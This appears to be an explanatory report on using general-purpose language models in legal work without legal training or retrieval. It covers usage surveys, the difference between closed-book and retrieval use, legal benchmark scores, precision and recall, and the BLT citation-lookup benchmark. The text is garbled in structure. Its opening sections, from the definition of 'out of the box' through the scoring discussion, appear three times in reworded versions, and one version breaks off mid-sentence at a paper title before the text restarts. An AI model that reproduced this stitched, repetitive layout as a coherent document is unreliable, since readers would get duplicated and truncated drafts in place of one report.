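# Using General-Purpose Language Models in Legal Practice Without Legal Training or Retrieval: Reliability and Assurance

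## What using a language model "out of the box" means in legal work

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that produces text in answer to a typed request, called a prompt. Its makers trained it on a very large and mixed body of writing, not for any one profession. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all run on such models. Lawyers use them, often out of the box, meaning that nobody has trained the model on the legal task or connected it to a legal database.

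A lawyer's client buys machine parts from a supplier that has delivered late three times, and the client wants to end the contract. The lawyer pastes the forty-page contract into a chatbot and asks whether the client may terminate, and on how much notice. In under a minute, the chatbot returns an answer that clause 14.2 allows termination for repeated delay on thirty days' notice, and that a court has read similar wording the same way in a named case. The lawyer now has to decide how much of this to check before advising the client.

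The parts of that reply have different origins. The clause number and the notice period ought to come from the pasted contract, where the lawyer can look them up. Whether three late deliveries amount to "repeated delay" depends on how the words apply to the facts. The court case was not in the contract, so it came from either the model's training or a web page the chatbot fetched. Any one of these can be wrong while the others are right, and the reply sounds equally confident throughout.

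Lawyers have specific terms for what needs checking here. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and lawyers refer to it by section and subsection. A holding is the point of law that a court decided in a case, as distinct from the judge's incidental remarks. Authority means the statutes, regulations and court decisions that a lawyer relies on to support a legal proposition. A citation is the reference that lets a reader find an authority. For example, *Lipman v. Massachusetts*, 311 F. Supp. 593 (D. Mass. 1970), is a 1970 decision of the federal trial court in Massachusetts, printed in volume 311 of the Federal Supplement, starting at page 593. A pincite adds the exact page or paragraph, so "311 F. Supp. 593, 595" refers to page 595.

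Lawyers now commonly paste legal questions into general chatbots. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of Texas attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those users, 63% use ChatGPT, while 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool made for lawyers. Roughly two in five Texas attorneys therefore use ChatGPT. The most common use of AI was legal research.

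Other surveys show similar results, though they count different things. Caixin's *律商联讯调研中国内地律师* (2026) covers a LexisNexis survey of 411 lawyers in mainland China, which found that 45% used only general-purpose AI, 48% used it together with legal AI, and 6% used only legal AI. ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training* (2026) reports a survey by the business platform 8am in which nearly 70% of legal professionals used general-purpose tools, up from 31% a year earlier. The 70% figure may slightly overstate use of general-purpose tools, because LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) lists legal-specific applications among the tools it covers. The 8am survey also found that 54% of respondents work at firms that provide no AI training.

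### Four configurations

"I use ChatGPT" leaves open what the model had to work with, and headlines about AI in law regularly run four arrangements together.

In closed-book use, the model answers from what it learned in training, without being given documents or searching for them. The training text of a large model contains a great deal of law, and "without legal training" means only that nobody has trained the model further for legal work.

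In document-supplied use, the lawyer pastes or uploads the contract, judgment or statute, and the model works from that text. Anything the answer needs from outside the document still comes from the model's training.

With retrieval, software searches the web or a legal database and adds the pages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Commercial legal research products work this way, using collections of vetted sources.

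Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of a particular task, such as several thousand correctly labeled contract clauses.

Using a language model "out of the box" means using it closed-book, with no outside sources, or with documents the lawyer supplies. The term excludes fine-tuned models and models connected to a legal database. Ordinary web search is harder to classify because the lawyer has added nothing, but the answer relies on retrieved pages. Results obtained with web search are best treated as retrieval results, whatever the product is called.

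Current chat products often search the web without being asked. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, although the administrator of a firm's account can control whether staff have search at all. In Claude, users turn search on or off in the chat window, but Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search* explains that the owner of a Team or Enterprise account must first enable it for the whole workspace. Two lawyers at different firms can therefore ask the same model the same question, and one may get an answer based only on the model's training while the other gets one that draws on the live web. Links to sources are the most visible sign that a search took place.

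One widely read comparison shows how easily this gets lost. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a company that tests AI models put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, to three legal research products and to a group of practising lawyers, who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing whose they were. ChatGPT scored 74% overall, the legal products up to 78%, and the lawyers 69%. It would be tempting to report that a general chatbot out of the box beats lawyers at research, but ChatGPT was searching the web by default. On eight questions it could not locate the right documents, and in such cases it would report the failure and then answer from its training anyway. So even within one test, one product moved between configurations. (The lawyers' shorter answers may also have cost them points, since the graders worked from reference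 answers with several required elements.)

How much the configuration matters depends on the question. The largest measured gains from search come from outside law. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of facts that change over time, such as company revenues and sports results, search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points over closed-book answers. Statutes change too, so a lawyer asking about a recently amended provision has reason to expect a similar gain.

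Retrieval can add almost nothing on exam questions about settled law. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), one model answered 92.7% of 300 Polish exam questions correctly closed-book, 94.3% when given the relevant article, and 96.3% with retrieval. None of these differences was statistically significant. The questions had three options, and the model could often eliminate the wrong ones without any source. Other researchers found closed-book scores between the mid-60s and the high 70s on a different Polish test in the same format, with substantial gains from retrieval.

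The most quoted pair of figures in the field also mixes configurations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that general-purpose models hallucinated (stated something false or unsupported as fact) at least 58% of the time, and retrieval-based legal research tools on 17% to 33% of queries. These figures come from two separate studies. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) attributes the 58% to GPT-4 in a 2024 study of questions about federal court cases, in which the worst model, Llama 2, reached 88%. The gap between the two figures therefore does not isolate the value of retrieval, and it is a poor guide to what a lawyer using a current model would see.

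Researchers also distinguish prompts by whether they contain examples. A zero-shot prompt gives only the instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples, such as five clauses with their correct labels. Both count as out of the box because neither alters the model. Most lawyers type zero-shot prompts, and Vals AI used them throughout, though it acknowledged that real research involves follow-up questions and added context. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) compared zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts, and few-shot prompts that included the text of the law. Every model made the smallest share of false references to laws and precedents when the prompt included the law.

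### Six jobs, and why a good score on one does not transfer

Lawyers ask these models to do different things. The lawyer with the supply contract might want to find text (what does clause 14.2 provide?), classify (which of the client's 300 contracts have a clause like it?), summarise a judgment, apply a rule to facts, cite authority for a proposition, or produce a whole document such as the termination letter. Law firms mostly use AI for the more open-ended of these tasks. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports a survey of more than 500 firms by the International Legal Technology Association. The top uses, each between 73% and 79%, were first drafts, meeting notes and summaries, legal research, and summarising or analysing long documents. Microsoft 365 Copilot was the most popular product, with 76% of firms using or exploring it. Claude, at 44%, was level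 with the leading legal products.

In *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 140 papers and found that researchers often turn legal tasks into classification because labels are easy to score. Nearly all the studies on predicting court judgments did this. Kelsall and colleagues consider classification and extraction suitable for analysing legal documents, but often superficial compared with the analysis a lawyer needs.

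There is direct evidence that performance differs between these jobs. In one 2023 experiment in their review, GPT-4 did well at sorting online posts by whether they breached hate-speech rules. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, performance fell and hallucinations increased. Newer models are similarly uneven. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 questions that required written answers.

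## What using a language model "out of the box" means in legal work

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that produces text in response to a typed request, called a prompt. Its makers trained it on a very large and varied body of writing, not for any one profession. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all run on such models. Lawyers use them, often out of the box, meaning as supplied, without further training on the legal task or a connection to a legal database.

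Suppose a lawyer's client buys machine parts from a supplier that has delivered late three times, and the client wants to end the contract. The lawyer pastes the forty-page contract into a chatbot and asks whether the client may terminate and how much notice it must give. A reply arrives in under a minute. According to the reply, clause 14.2 allows termination for repeated delay and the notice period is thirty days. It also cites a case in which a court read similar wording the same way. The lawyer now has to decide how much of this to check before advising the client.

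The parts of that reply have different origins. The clause number and notice period should come from the pasted contract, where the lawyer can check them. Deciding whether three late deliveries amount to "repeated delay" requires applying that phrase to the facts. The court case was not in the contract, so it came from either the model's training or a web page the chatbot fetched. Any of these parts can be wrong while the others are right, and the reply sounds equally confident throughout.

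Lawyers use these terms for what needs checking. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and lawyers refer to it by section and subsection. A holding is the point of law that a court decided in a case, as distinct from the judge's other remarks. Authority means the statutes, regulations and court decisions that a lawyer relies on to support a legal proposition. A citation is the reference that lets a reader find an authority. For example, *Lipman v. Massachusetts*, 311 F. Supp. 593 (D. Mass. 1970), is a 1970 decision of the federal trial court in Massachusetts that starts at page 593 of volume 311 of the Federal Supplement. A pincite also gives the exact page or paragraph, so "311 F. Supp. 593, 595" refers to page 595.

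Lawyers now commonly put legal questions to general chatbots. The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of Texas attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those users, 63% use ChatGPT, or roughly two in five Texas attorneys, while 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool made for lawyers. Attorneys most often used AI for legal research.

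Other surveys found similar results, though they count different things. A LexisNexis survey of 411 lawyers in mainland China, reported in Caixin's *律商联讯调研中国内地律师* (2026), found that 45% used only general-purpose AI, 48% used it together with legal AI, and 6% used only legal AI. The business platform 8am found that nearly 70% of legal professionals used general-purpose tools, up from 31% a year before, according to ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training* (2026). That figure may be somewhat too high, because LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) lists legal-specific applications among the tools included in the figure. In the 8am survey, 54% said their firms provide no AI training.

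### Four configurations

"I use ChatGPT" leaves open what the model had to work with, and headlines about AI in law regularly run four arrangements together.

In closed-book use, the model answers from what it learned in training, without a supplied document or a search. A large model's training text contains a good deal of law, and "without legal training" means only that nobody has trained the model further for legal work.

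In document-supplied use, the lawyer pastes or uploads the contract, judgment or statute, and the model works from that text. Anything the answer needs from outside the document still comes from the model's training.

With retrieval, software searches the web or a legal database and gives the model the pages it finds before the model answers. Many commercial legal research products work this way.

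Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers continue its training on examples of a particular task, such as several thousand correctly labeled contract clauses.

Using a model "out of the box" covers closed-book and document-supplied use, but not use of a fine-tuned model or one connected to a legal database. Ordinary web search is harder to classify because the lawyer has added nothing, but the answer relies on fetched pages. It is safest to treat any result that relied on web search as a retrieval result, whatever the product is called.

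Current chat products often search the web unprompted. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, although the administrator of a firm's account can control whether staff have search at all. In Claude, users turn search on or off in the chat window, but Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search* explains that the owner of a Team or Enterprise account must first enable it for the whole workspace. Two lawyers at different firms can therefore ask the same model the same question, and one may get an answer based only on the model's training while the other gets one based on a web search. Links to sources are the most visible sign that a search took place.

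A 2025 comparison shows how easily this gets lost. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a company that tests AI models put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, to three legal research products and to a group of lawyers, who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing whose they were. ChatGPT scored 74% overall, the legal products up to 78%, and the lawyers 69%. It would be tempting to report that a general chatbot out of the box beats lawyers at research, but ChatGPT was searching the web by default. On eight questions it could not locate the right documents, and in such cases it would report the failure and then answer from its training anyway. So even within one test, one product moved between configurations. (The lawyers' shorter answers may also have cost them points, by leaving out elements that the reference answers contained.)

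How much the configuration matters depends on the question. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points, compared with answering without it, on questions about facts that change over time, such as company revenues and sports results. The study did not cover law, but statutes also change, so a lawyer asking about a recently amended provision has reason to expect a similar gain.

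Retrieval can add little accuracy on exam questions. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), one model answered 92.7% of 300 Polish law questions correctly closed-book, 94.3% when given the relevant article of the law, and 96.3% with retrieval. The retrieval score was not statistically significantly different from either of the other two. Each question had three options, and the model could often eliminate the wrong ones without any source. Other researchers found closed-book scores between the mid-60s and the high 70s on a Polish test in the same format, with substantial gains from retrieval.

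*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites the much-quoted figures that general-purpose models hallucinated (stated something false or unsupported as fact) at least 58% of the time, and retrieval-based legal research tools did so on 17% to 33% of queries. These figures come from two separate studies. The 58% figure is for GPT-4, from a 2024 study of questions about federal court cases, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). The gap between the figures therefore does not isolate the effect of retrieval, and it is a poor guide to what a lawyer using a current model would see.

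A zero-shot prompt gives only the instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds some worked examples, such as five clauses with the correct label beside each. Neither alters the model, so both count as out of the box. A lawyer who only types a question is writing a zero-shot prompt. Vals AI used zero-shot prompts throughout, but acknowledged that real research involves follow-up questions and added context. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) compared zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts, and few-shot prompts that included the text of the law. Every model had its lowest share of false references to laws and precedents when the prompt included that text.

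### Six jobs, and why a good score on one does not transfer

Lawyers use these models for different kinds of task. The lawyer with the supply contract might want to find text (the wording of clause 14.2), classify (which of the client's 300 contracts have a similar clause), summarise a judgment, apply a rule to facts, cite authority for a proposition, or draft a whole document such as the termination letter. Law firms mostly use AI for the more open-ended of these tasks. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports on an International Legal Technology Association survey of more than 500 firms. The top uses, each between 73% and 79%, were first drafts, meeting notes and summaries, legal research, and work on long documents. Microsoft 365 Copilot was the most used product, at 76% of firms, and Claude, at 44%, was level with the leading legal products.

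Research has mostly focused on other uses. Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 140 papers in *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* and found that researchers often turn legal tasks into classification problems. Nearly all the studies on predicting court judgments did this. Kelsall and colleagues consider classification and extraction suitable for analysing legal documents, but often superficial compared with the analysis a lawyer needs.

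A model that classifies text well may do worse when it also has to explain its answers. In a 2023 experiment covered by the review, GPT-4 did well at sorting online posts by whether they breached hate-speech rules. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, performance fell and hallucinations increased.

Newer models are uneven in a similar way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice and 737 written-answer questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right but scored only 0.447 on written answers, which were graded automatically for correctness, from 0 to 1, by their agreement with a reference answer. That score does not mean the model was wrong more than half the time. Comparing models is more informative, and it shows that models with similar multiple-choice results can differ on written answers.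 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 got 85.9% and 85.6% on multiple choice, but 0.451 and 0.389 on written answers.

Rankings also differ between legal tests. On Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian court cases, xAI's Grok 4.3 came first with 79.3%, six points ahead of OpenAI's GPT 5.1. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which covers six kinds of legal reasoning task, Grok 4.3 ranked 32nd in October. Some of the models above it are newer than the *CaseLaw* results, but GPT 5.1, which is on both lists, also ranked above it on *LegalBench*.

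### Reading a score

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, divide legal tests into decision tasks, where the model chooses, ranks or predicts, and generation tasks, where it writes. Decision tasks can be scored by counting. For example, a lawyer might ask a model to flag the 50 change-of-control clauses (which take effect when a company gets a new owner) in a set of 1,000 contract clauses.

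| | Change-of-control clause | Any other clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all clauses that the model handled correctly, which is (40 + 930) / 1,000, or 97%. Precision is the share of flagged clauses that are change-of-control clauses, which is 40 / 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of change-of-control clauses that the model found, which is 40 / 50, or 80%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73 here. It is low whenever either precision or recall is low.

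The base rate is the share of items that belong to the category, here 5%. At that rate, a model that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate, so 97% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 5 of the 1,000 clauses were genuine and the model made errors at the same rates, it would find 4 of them and raise about 21 false alarms, and precision would drop to 16%. Which error matters more depends on the work. In a review before a company purchase, missing a clause can cost the client far more than reading twenty extra ones.

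Written answers are harder to score, and an automatic measure can miss what a lawyer cares about most. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*

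## What using a language model "out of the box" means in legal work

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that produces text in answer to a typed request, called a prompt. Its makers trained it on a very large and mixed body of writing, not for any one profession. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all run on such models. Lawyers use these models, often "out of the box", meaning that nobody has trained the model on the legal task or connected it to a legal database.

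Suppose a lawyer's client wants to end a contract for machine parts because the supplier has delivered late three times. The lawyer pastes the forty-page contract into a chatbot and asks whether the client may terminate, and on how much notice. In under a minute, the chatbot replies that clause 14.2 allows termination for repeated delay, that the notice period is thirty days, and that a court has read similar wording the same way in a case it names. The lawyer now has to decide how much of this to check before advising the client.

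The parts of that reply have different origins. The clause number and the notice period ought to come from the pasted contract, where the lawyer can look them up. Deciding whether three late deliveries amount to "repeated delay" requires applying that phrase to the facts. The court case was not in the contract, so it came from either the model's training or a web page the chatbot fetched. Any one of these can be wrong while the others are right, and the wording sounds equally confident throughout.

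Lawyers use specific terms for the things that need checking. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and lawyers refer to it by section and subsection. A holding is the point of law that a court decided in a case, as distinct from the judge's incidental remarks. Authority means the statutes, regulations and court decisions that a lawyer relies on to support a legal proposition. A citation is the reference that lets a reader find an authority. For example, *Lipman v. Massachusetts*, 311 F. Supp. 593 (D. Mass. 1970) refers to a 1970 decision of the federal trial court in Massachusetts, which starts at page 593 in volume 311 of a series called the Federal Supplement. A pincite also gives the exact page or paragraph, so "311 F. Supp. 593, 595" refers to page 595.

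Asking a general chatbot legal questions is now ordinary practice. The State Bar of Texas reported in *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) that 62% of Texas attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those users, 63% use ChatGPT, or roughly two in five Texas attorneys, while 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool made for lawyers. Legal research was the most common use of AI.

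Other surveys show a similar pattern, though they count different things. A LexisNexis survey of 411 lawyers in mainland China, reported in Caixin's *律商联讯调研中国内地律师* (2026), found that 45% used only general-purpose AI, 48% used it together with legal AI, and 6% used legal AI alone. A survey by the business platform 8am found that nearly 70% of legal professionals use general-purpose tools, up from 31% a year earlier, according to ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training* (2026). That figure may be somewhat too high, because it includes some legal-specific applications, according to LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). In the 8am survey, 54% said their firms provide no AI training.

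### Four configurations

"I use ChatGPT" leaves open what the model had to work with, and headlines about AI in law regularly run four arrangements together.

In closed-book use, the model answers from what it learned in training, without searching or being given documents. "Without legal training" means only that nobody has trained the model further for legal work. A large model's original training text still contains a good deal of law.

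In document-supplied use, the lawyer pastes or uploads the contract, judgment or statute, and the model works from that text. The model still relies on its training for any other information it needs to answer.

With retrieval, software searches the web or a legal database and adds the pages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Many commercial legal research products work this way.

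Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on examples of a particular task, such as several thousand contract clauses, each correctly labeled.

Using a language model "out of the box" includes closed-book use and use with supplied documents. It excludes fine-tuned models and models connected to a legal database. Ordinary web search is harder to classify because the lawyer has added nothing, but the answer relies on retrieved pages. It is safest to treat results that relied on web search as retrieval results, whatever the product is called.

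Current chat products often search the web unprompted. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, although the administrator of a firm's account can control whether staff have search at all. In Claude, users switch search on or off in the chat window, and Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search* explains that the owner of a Team or Enterprise account must first enable it for the whole workspace. Two lawyers at different firms can therefore ask the same model the same question, and one may get an answer based only on the model's training while the other gets one based on a web search. Links to sources are the most visible sign that a search took place.

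A 2025 comparison shows how easily this gets lost. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a company that tests AI models put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, to three legal research products and to a group of lawyers, who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing whose they were. ChatGPT scored 74% overall, the legal products up to 78%, and the lawyers 69%. It would be tempting to report that a general chatbot out of the box beats lawyers at research, but ChatGPT was searching the web by default. On eight questions it could not locate the right documents, and in such cases it would report the failure and then answer from its training anyway. So even within one test, one product moved between configurations. (The lawyers' shorter answers may also have cost them points, by leaving out elements that the reference answers contained.)

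How much the configuration matters depends on the question. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a non-legal study of facts that change over time, such as company revenues and sports results, search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points over closed-book answers. Statutes change too, so a lawyer asking about a recently amended provision can reasonably expect a similar gain from search.

Retrieval can add very little on exam questions. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), one model answered 92.7% of 300 Polish law questions correctly closed-book, 94.3% when it received the relevant article of the law, and 96.3% with retrieval. The gain from retrieval was not statistically significant. Each question had three options, and the model could often eliminate the wrong ones without any source. Other researchers found closed-book scores between the mid-60s and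 the high 70s on a Polish test in the same format, with substantial gains from retrieval.

Two often-quoted hallucination rates come from separate studies of differently configured systems. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that general-purpose models hallucinated (stated something false or unsupported as fact) at least 58% of the time, and that retrieval-based legal research tools did so on 17% to 33% of queries. The 58% figure is for GPT-4 in a 2024 study of questions about federal court cases, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). The gap between the two rates therefore does not isolate the value of retrieval, and it is a poor guide to what a lawyer using a current model would see.

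A zero-shot prompt gives only the instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds some worked examples, such as five clauses with their correct labels. Neither alters the model, so both count as out of the box. A lawyer who just types a question is writing a zero-shot prompt. Vals AI used zero-shot prompts throughout, but conceded that real research involves follow-up questions and added context. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) compared zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts, and few-shot prompts that included the text of the law. For every model, the share of false references to laws and precedents was lowest when the prompt included the text of the law.

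### Six jobs, and why a good score on one does not transfer

Lawyers use these models for different kinds of task. The lawyer with the supply contract might want to find text (what exactly does clause 14.2 provide?), classify (which of the client's 300 contracts have a clause like it?), summarise a judgment, apply a rule to facts, cite authority for a proposition, or produce a whole document such as the termination letter. Law firms mostly use AI for the more open-ended of these tasks. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 500 firms by the International Legal Technology Association. The top uses, each between 73% and 79%, were first drafts, meeting notes and summaries, legal research, and work on long documents. Microsoft 365 Copilot was the most widely used product, at 76% of firms, and Claude, at 44%, was level with the leading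 legal products.

Research has concentrated on other uses of language models. Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 140 papers for *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* and found that researchers often treat legal tasks as classification problems, as nearly all the studies on predicting court judgments did. Kelsall and colleagues accept classification and extraction as suitable tasks for analysing legal documents, but consider them often superficial compared with the analysis a lawyer needs.

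There is direct evidence that a model can do one of these jobs well and another less well. In a 2023 experiment in the review, GPT-4 did well at sorting online posts by whether they breached hate-speech rules. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, performance fell and hallucinations increased.

Newer models are uneven in a similar way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 questions that called for a written answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right but scored only 0.447 for the correctness of its written answers. That score is an automatic measure of agreement with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it does not mean that the model was wrong more than half the time. Comparing models is more informative. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 were nearly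 tied on multiple choice, at 85.9% and 85.6%, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.451 on written answers and GLM 5.2 only 0.389, a gap that could not have been predicted from their multiple-choice results.

Rankings also differ between legal tests. On Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian court cases, xAI's Grok 4.3 came first with 79.3%, six points ahead of OpenAI's GPT 5.1. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which covers six kinds of legal reasoning task, Grok 4.3 ranked 32nd in October. Some of the models above it are newer than the CaseLaw results, but GPT 5.1 was in both rankings and placed ahead of Grok 4.3 on LegalBench.

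### Reading a score

*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides legal tests into decision tasks, where the model chooses, ranks or predicts, and generation tasks, where it writes. Decision tasks can be scored by simple counting. For example, if a lawyer asks a model to flag the 50 change-of-control clauses (clauses that take effect when a company gets a new owner) in a set of 1,000 contract clauses, the lawyer can count how many of the 50 it flagged.

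| | Change-of-control clause | Any other clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, the share of all clauses that the model classified correctly, is (40 + 930) / 1,000, or 97%. Precision, the share of flagged clauses that are change-of-control clauses, is 40 / 60, or 67%. Recall, the share of change-of-control clauses that the model flagged, is 40 / 50, or 80%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. It is low whenever either is low.

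The base rate is the share of items that belong to the category, here 5%. At that rate, 97% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a model that flagged nothing would score 95%. Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 5 of the 1,000 clauses were genuine and the model made errors at the same rates, it would find 4 of them and raise about 21 false alarms, so precision would drop to 16%. Which error matters more depends on the work. In a review before a company purchase, a missed clause can cost the client far more than reading twenty extra ones.

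Written answers are harder to score, and an automatic measure can miss what a lawyer cares about most. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested the model Qwen2.5 on questions about financial regulation, with and without the relevant passages. A standard automatic score fell only from 0.668 to 0.657 when the passages were removed. Yet inspection showed that the answers written without them were plausible but misstated duties, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. These answers did better on the part of the score that penalises contradicting the source, because answers that don't commit to a specific provision contain little that could contradict it.

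### The question since 2023

In *BLT*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested the best public models of the day, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, on clerical tasks such as reading out one numbered line of a witness's testimony. The poor results led them to doubt the models' "current reliability as-is for legal practice".

Those models have since been superseded. On LegalBench, GPT-3.5, a contemporary of GPT-4, scores 64.4%, the later GPT-4 Turbo 80.5%, and the October 2026 leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.6%. Progress at the top has slowed, with fewer than three points between first place and twentieth, and the leader still gets more than one item in nine wrong. False citations also keep reaching the courts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports that prominent law firms filed some as recently as April 2026.

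## Finding and quoting a passage in a document the model has been given

The lawyer with the supply contract sometimes only wants the exact wording of clause 14.2. The contract is already in the prompt, so this takes no legal knowledge or search. But the other tasks depend on it. A model that works from clause 14.3 instead will give bad advice on termination, however well it reasons. Blair-Stanek and colleagues had seen this kind of error before they built BLT. They gave GPT-3 a section of the US tax code and asked whether Alice's relationship to Bob fell under section 152(d)(2)(C). GPT-3 used the text of section 152(d)(2)(D) and got the answer wrong.

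### The BLT benchmark

BLT (Basic Legal Text) tests lookup alone, using deposition transcripts, invented statutes and the US Code. A deposition transcript records a witness's sworn answers to lawyers' questions before trial. It typically has 25 numbered lines per page, and lawyers cite it by page and line. Blair-Stanek and colleagues took 33,176 lines from transcripts in federal court files and renumbered them in case the originals were in a model's training data. The invented statutes have nested subsections like real ones but define made-up words, so they cannot have been in any model's training data. The US Code, the official compilation of permanent federal statutes, is on many public websites, and the models had almost certainly been trained on it.

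In one of the shortest tasks, the model must give the exact citation for the definition of "roussiont" in an invented section 5217. Subsection (a) defines a "cleight" as any baitisolist or any roussiont, (b) defines a baitisolist as any ballinated or any caset, and (c) defines a roussiont as any dicemercu or any accodpoileare. The correct answer is section 5217(c), but GPT-4 answered section 5217(b), which does not contain the word.

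Each of the eleven tasks comes in six sizes, with prompts of up to 4,000 tokens at the smallest and up to 128,000 at the largest (a token is a word or a piece of one). The smallest transcripts run to one or two pages and the largest to 120 or 140. Every task has 100 test prompts at each size, so one answer is worth one percentage point and a gap of two or three points means little. The scoring ignored capitals and spacing. Blair-Stanek and colleagues designed the tasks so that a paralegal, or someone with no legal background, could score at or near 100%, but they don't report testing any human readers.

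The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the version of the study published in November 2024.

| Task | GPT-4, smallest prompts | Claude 3.5, smallest prompts | GPT-4o, smallest prompts | GPT-4o, largest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript: cite the line with these words | 82 | 96 | 88 | 53 |
| Transcript: give the text of a cited line | 78 | 80 | 84 | 10 |
| Invented statute: cite the place with these words | 88 | 100 | 99 | 36 |
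| Invented statute: give the text at a citation | 97 | 99 | 90 | 18 |
| Invented statute: cite the definition of a term | 90 | 100 | 98 | 72 |
| Invented statute: name the term defined at a citation | 100 | 100 | 98 | 49 |
| US Code: cite the place with these words | 98 | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| US Code: give the text at a citation | 93 | 97 | 91 | 30 |
| US Code: give the text at a citation, after a small amendment | 93 | 97 | 94 | 28 |
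| US Code: cite the definition of a term | 98 | 98 | 97 | 88 |
| US Code: name the term defined at a citation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Average | 92.5 | 97.0 | 94.4 | 50.1 |

The models had respectable average scores on short prompts but did worse at finding a cited line in a transcript. Claude 3.5, the best model in the study, got this wrong one time in five when given no more than two pages. GPT-4o failed 13% of the time on a single page of 15 lines.

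Scores generally fell as prompts got longer. GPT-4o's average went from 94.4% to 83.0%, 78.4% and 68.2% as the prompt size doubled, recovered slightly to 72.2%, and then dropped to 50.1%. Every other model declined at each step. Claude 3.5's score for giving the text of a cited transcript line fell to 35% once the prompt held 30 to 80 pages. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether page breaks could explain part of the decline. GPT-4 located a quoted line correctly in 91% of one-page transcripts and 84% of two-page ones. It scored 84.8% when they put 50 lines on a single page, so length was the cause.

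Most of the errors were near misses. On 1,000 new transcript prompts, when GPT-4 cited the wrong line, it was mostly the one directly after the right line. When asked for the text of a line, it most often erred by giving a neighbouring line, and on one-page transcripts it frequently gave the right line plus part of the next or previous one. Asked for a line consisting only of the word "apologize", it returned the whole sentence. That is an understandable mistake, but a cite-checker cannot use the result.

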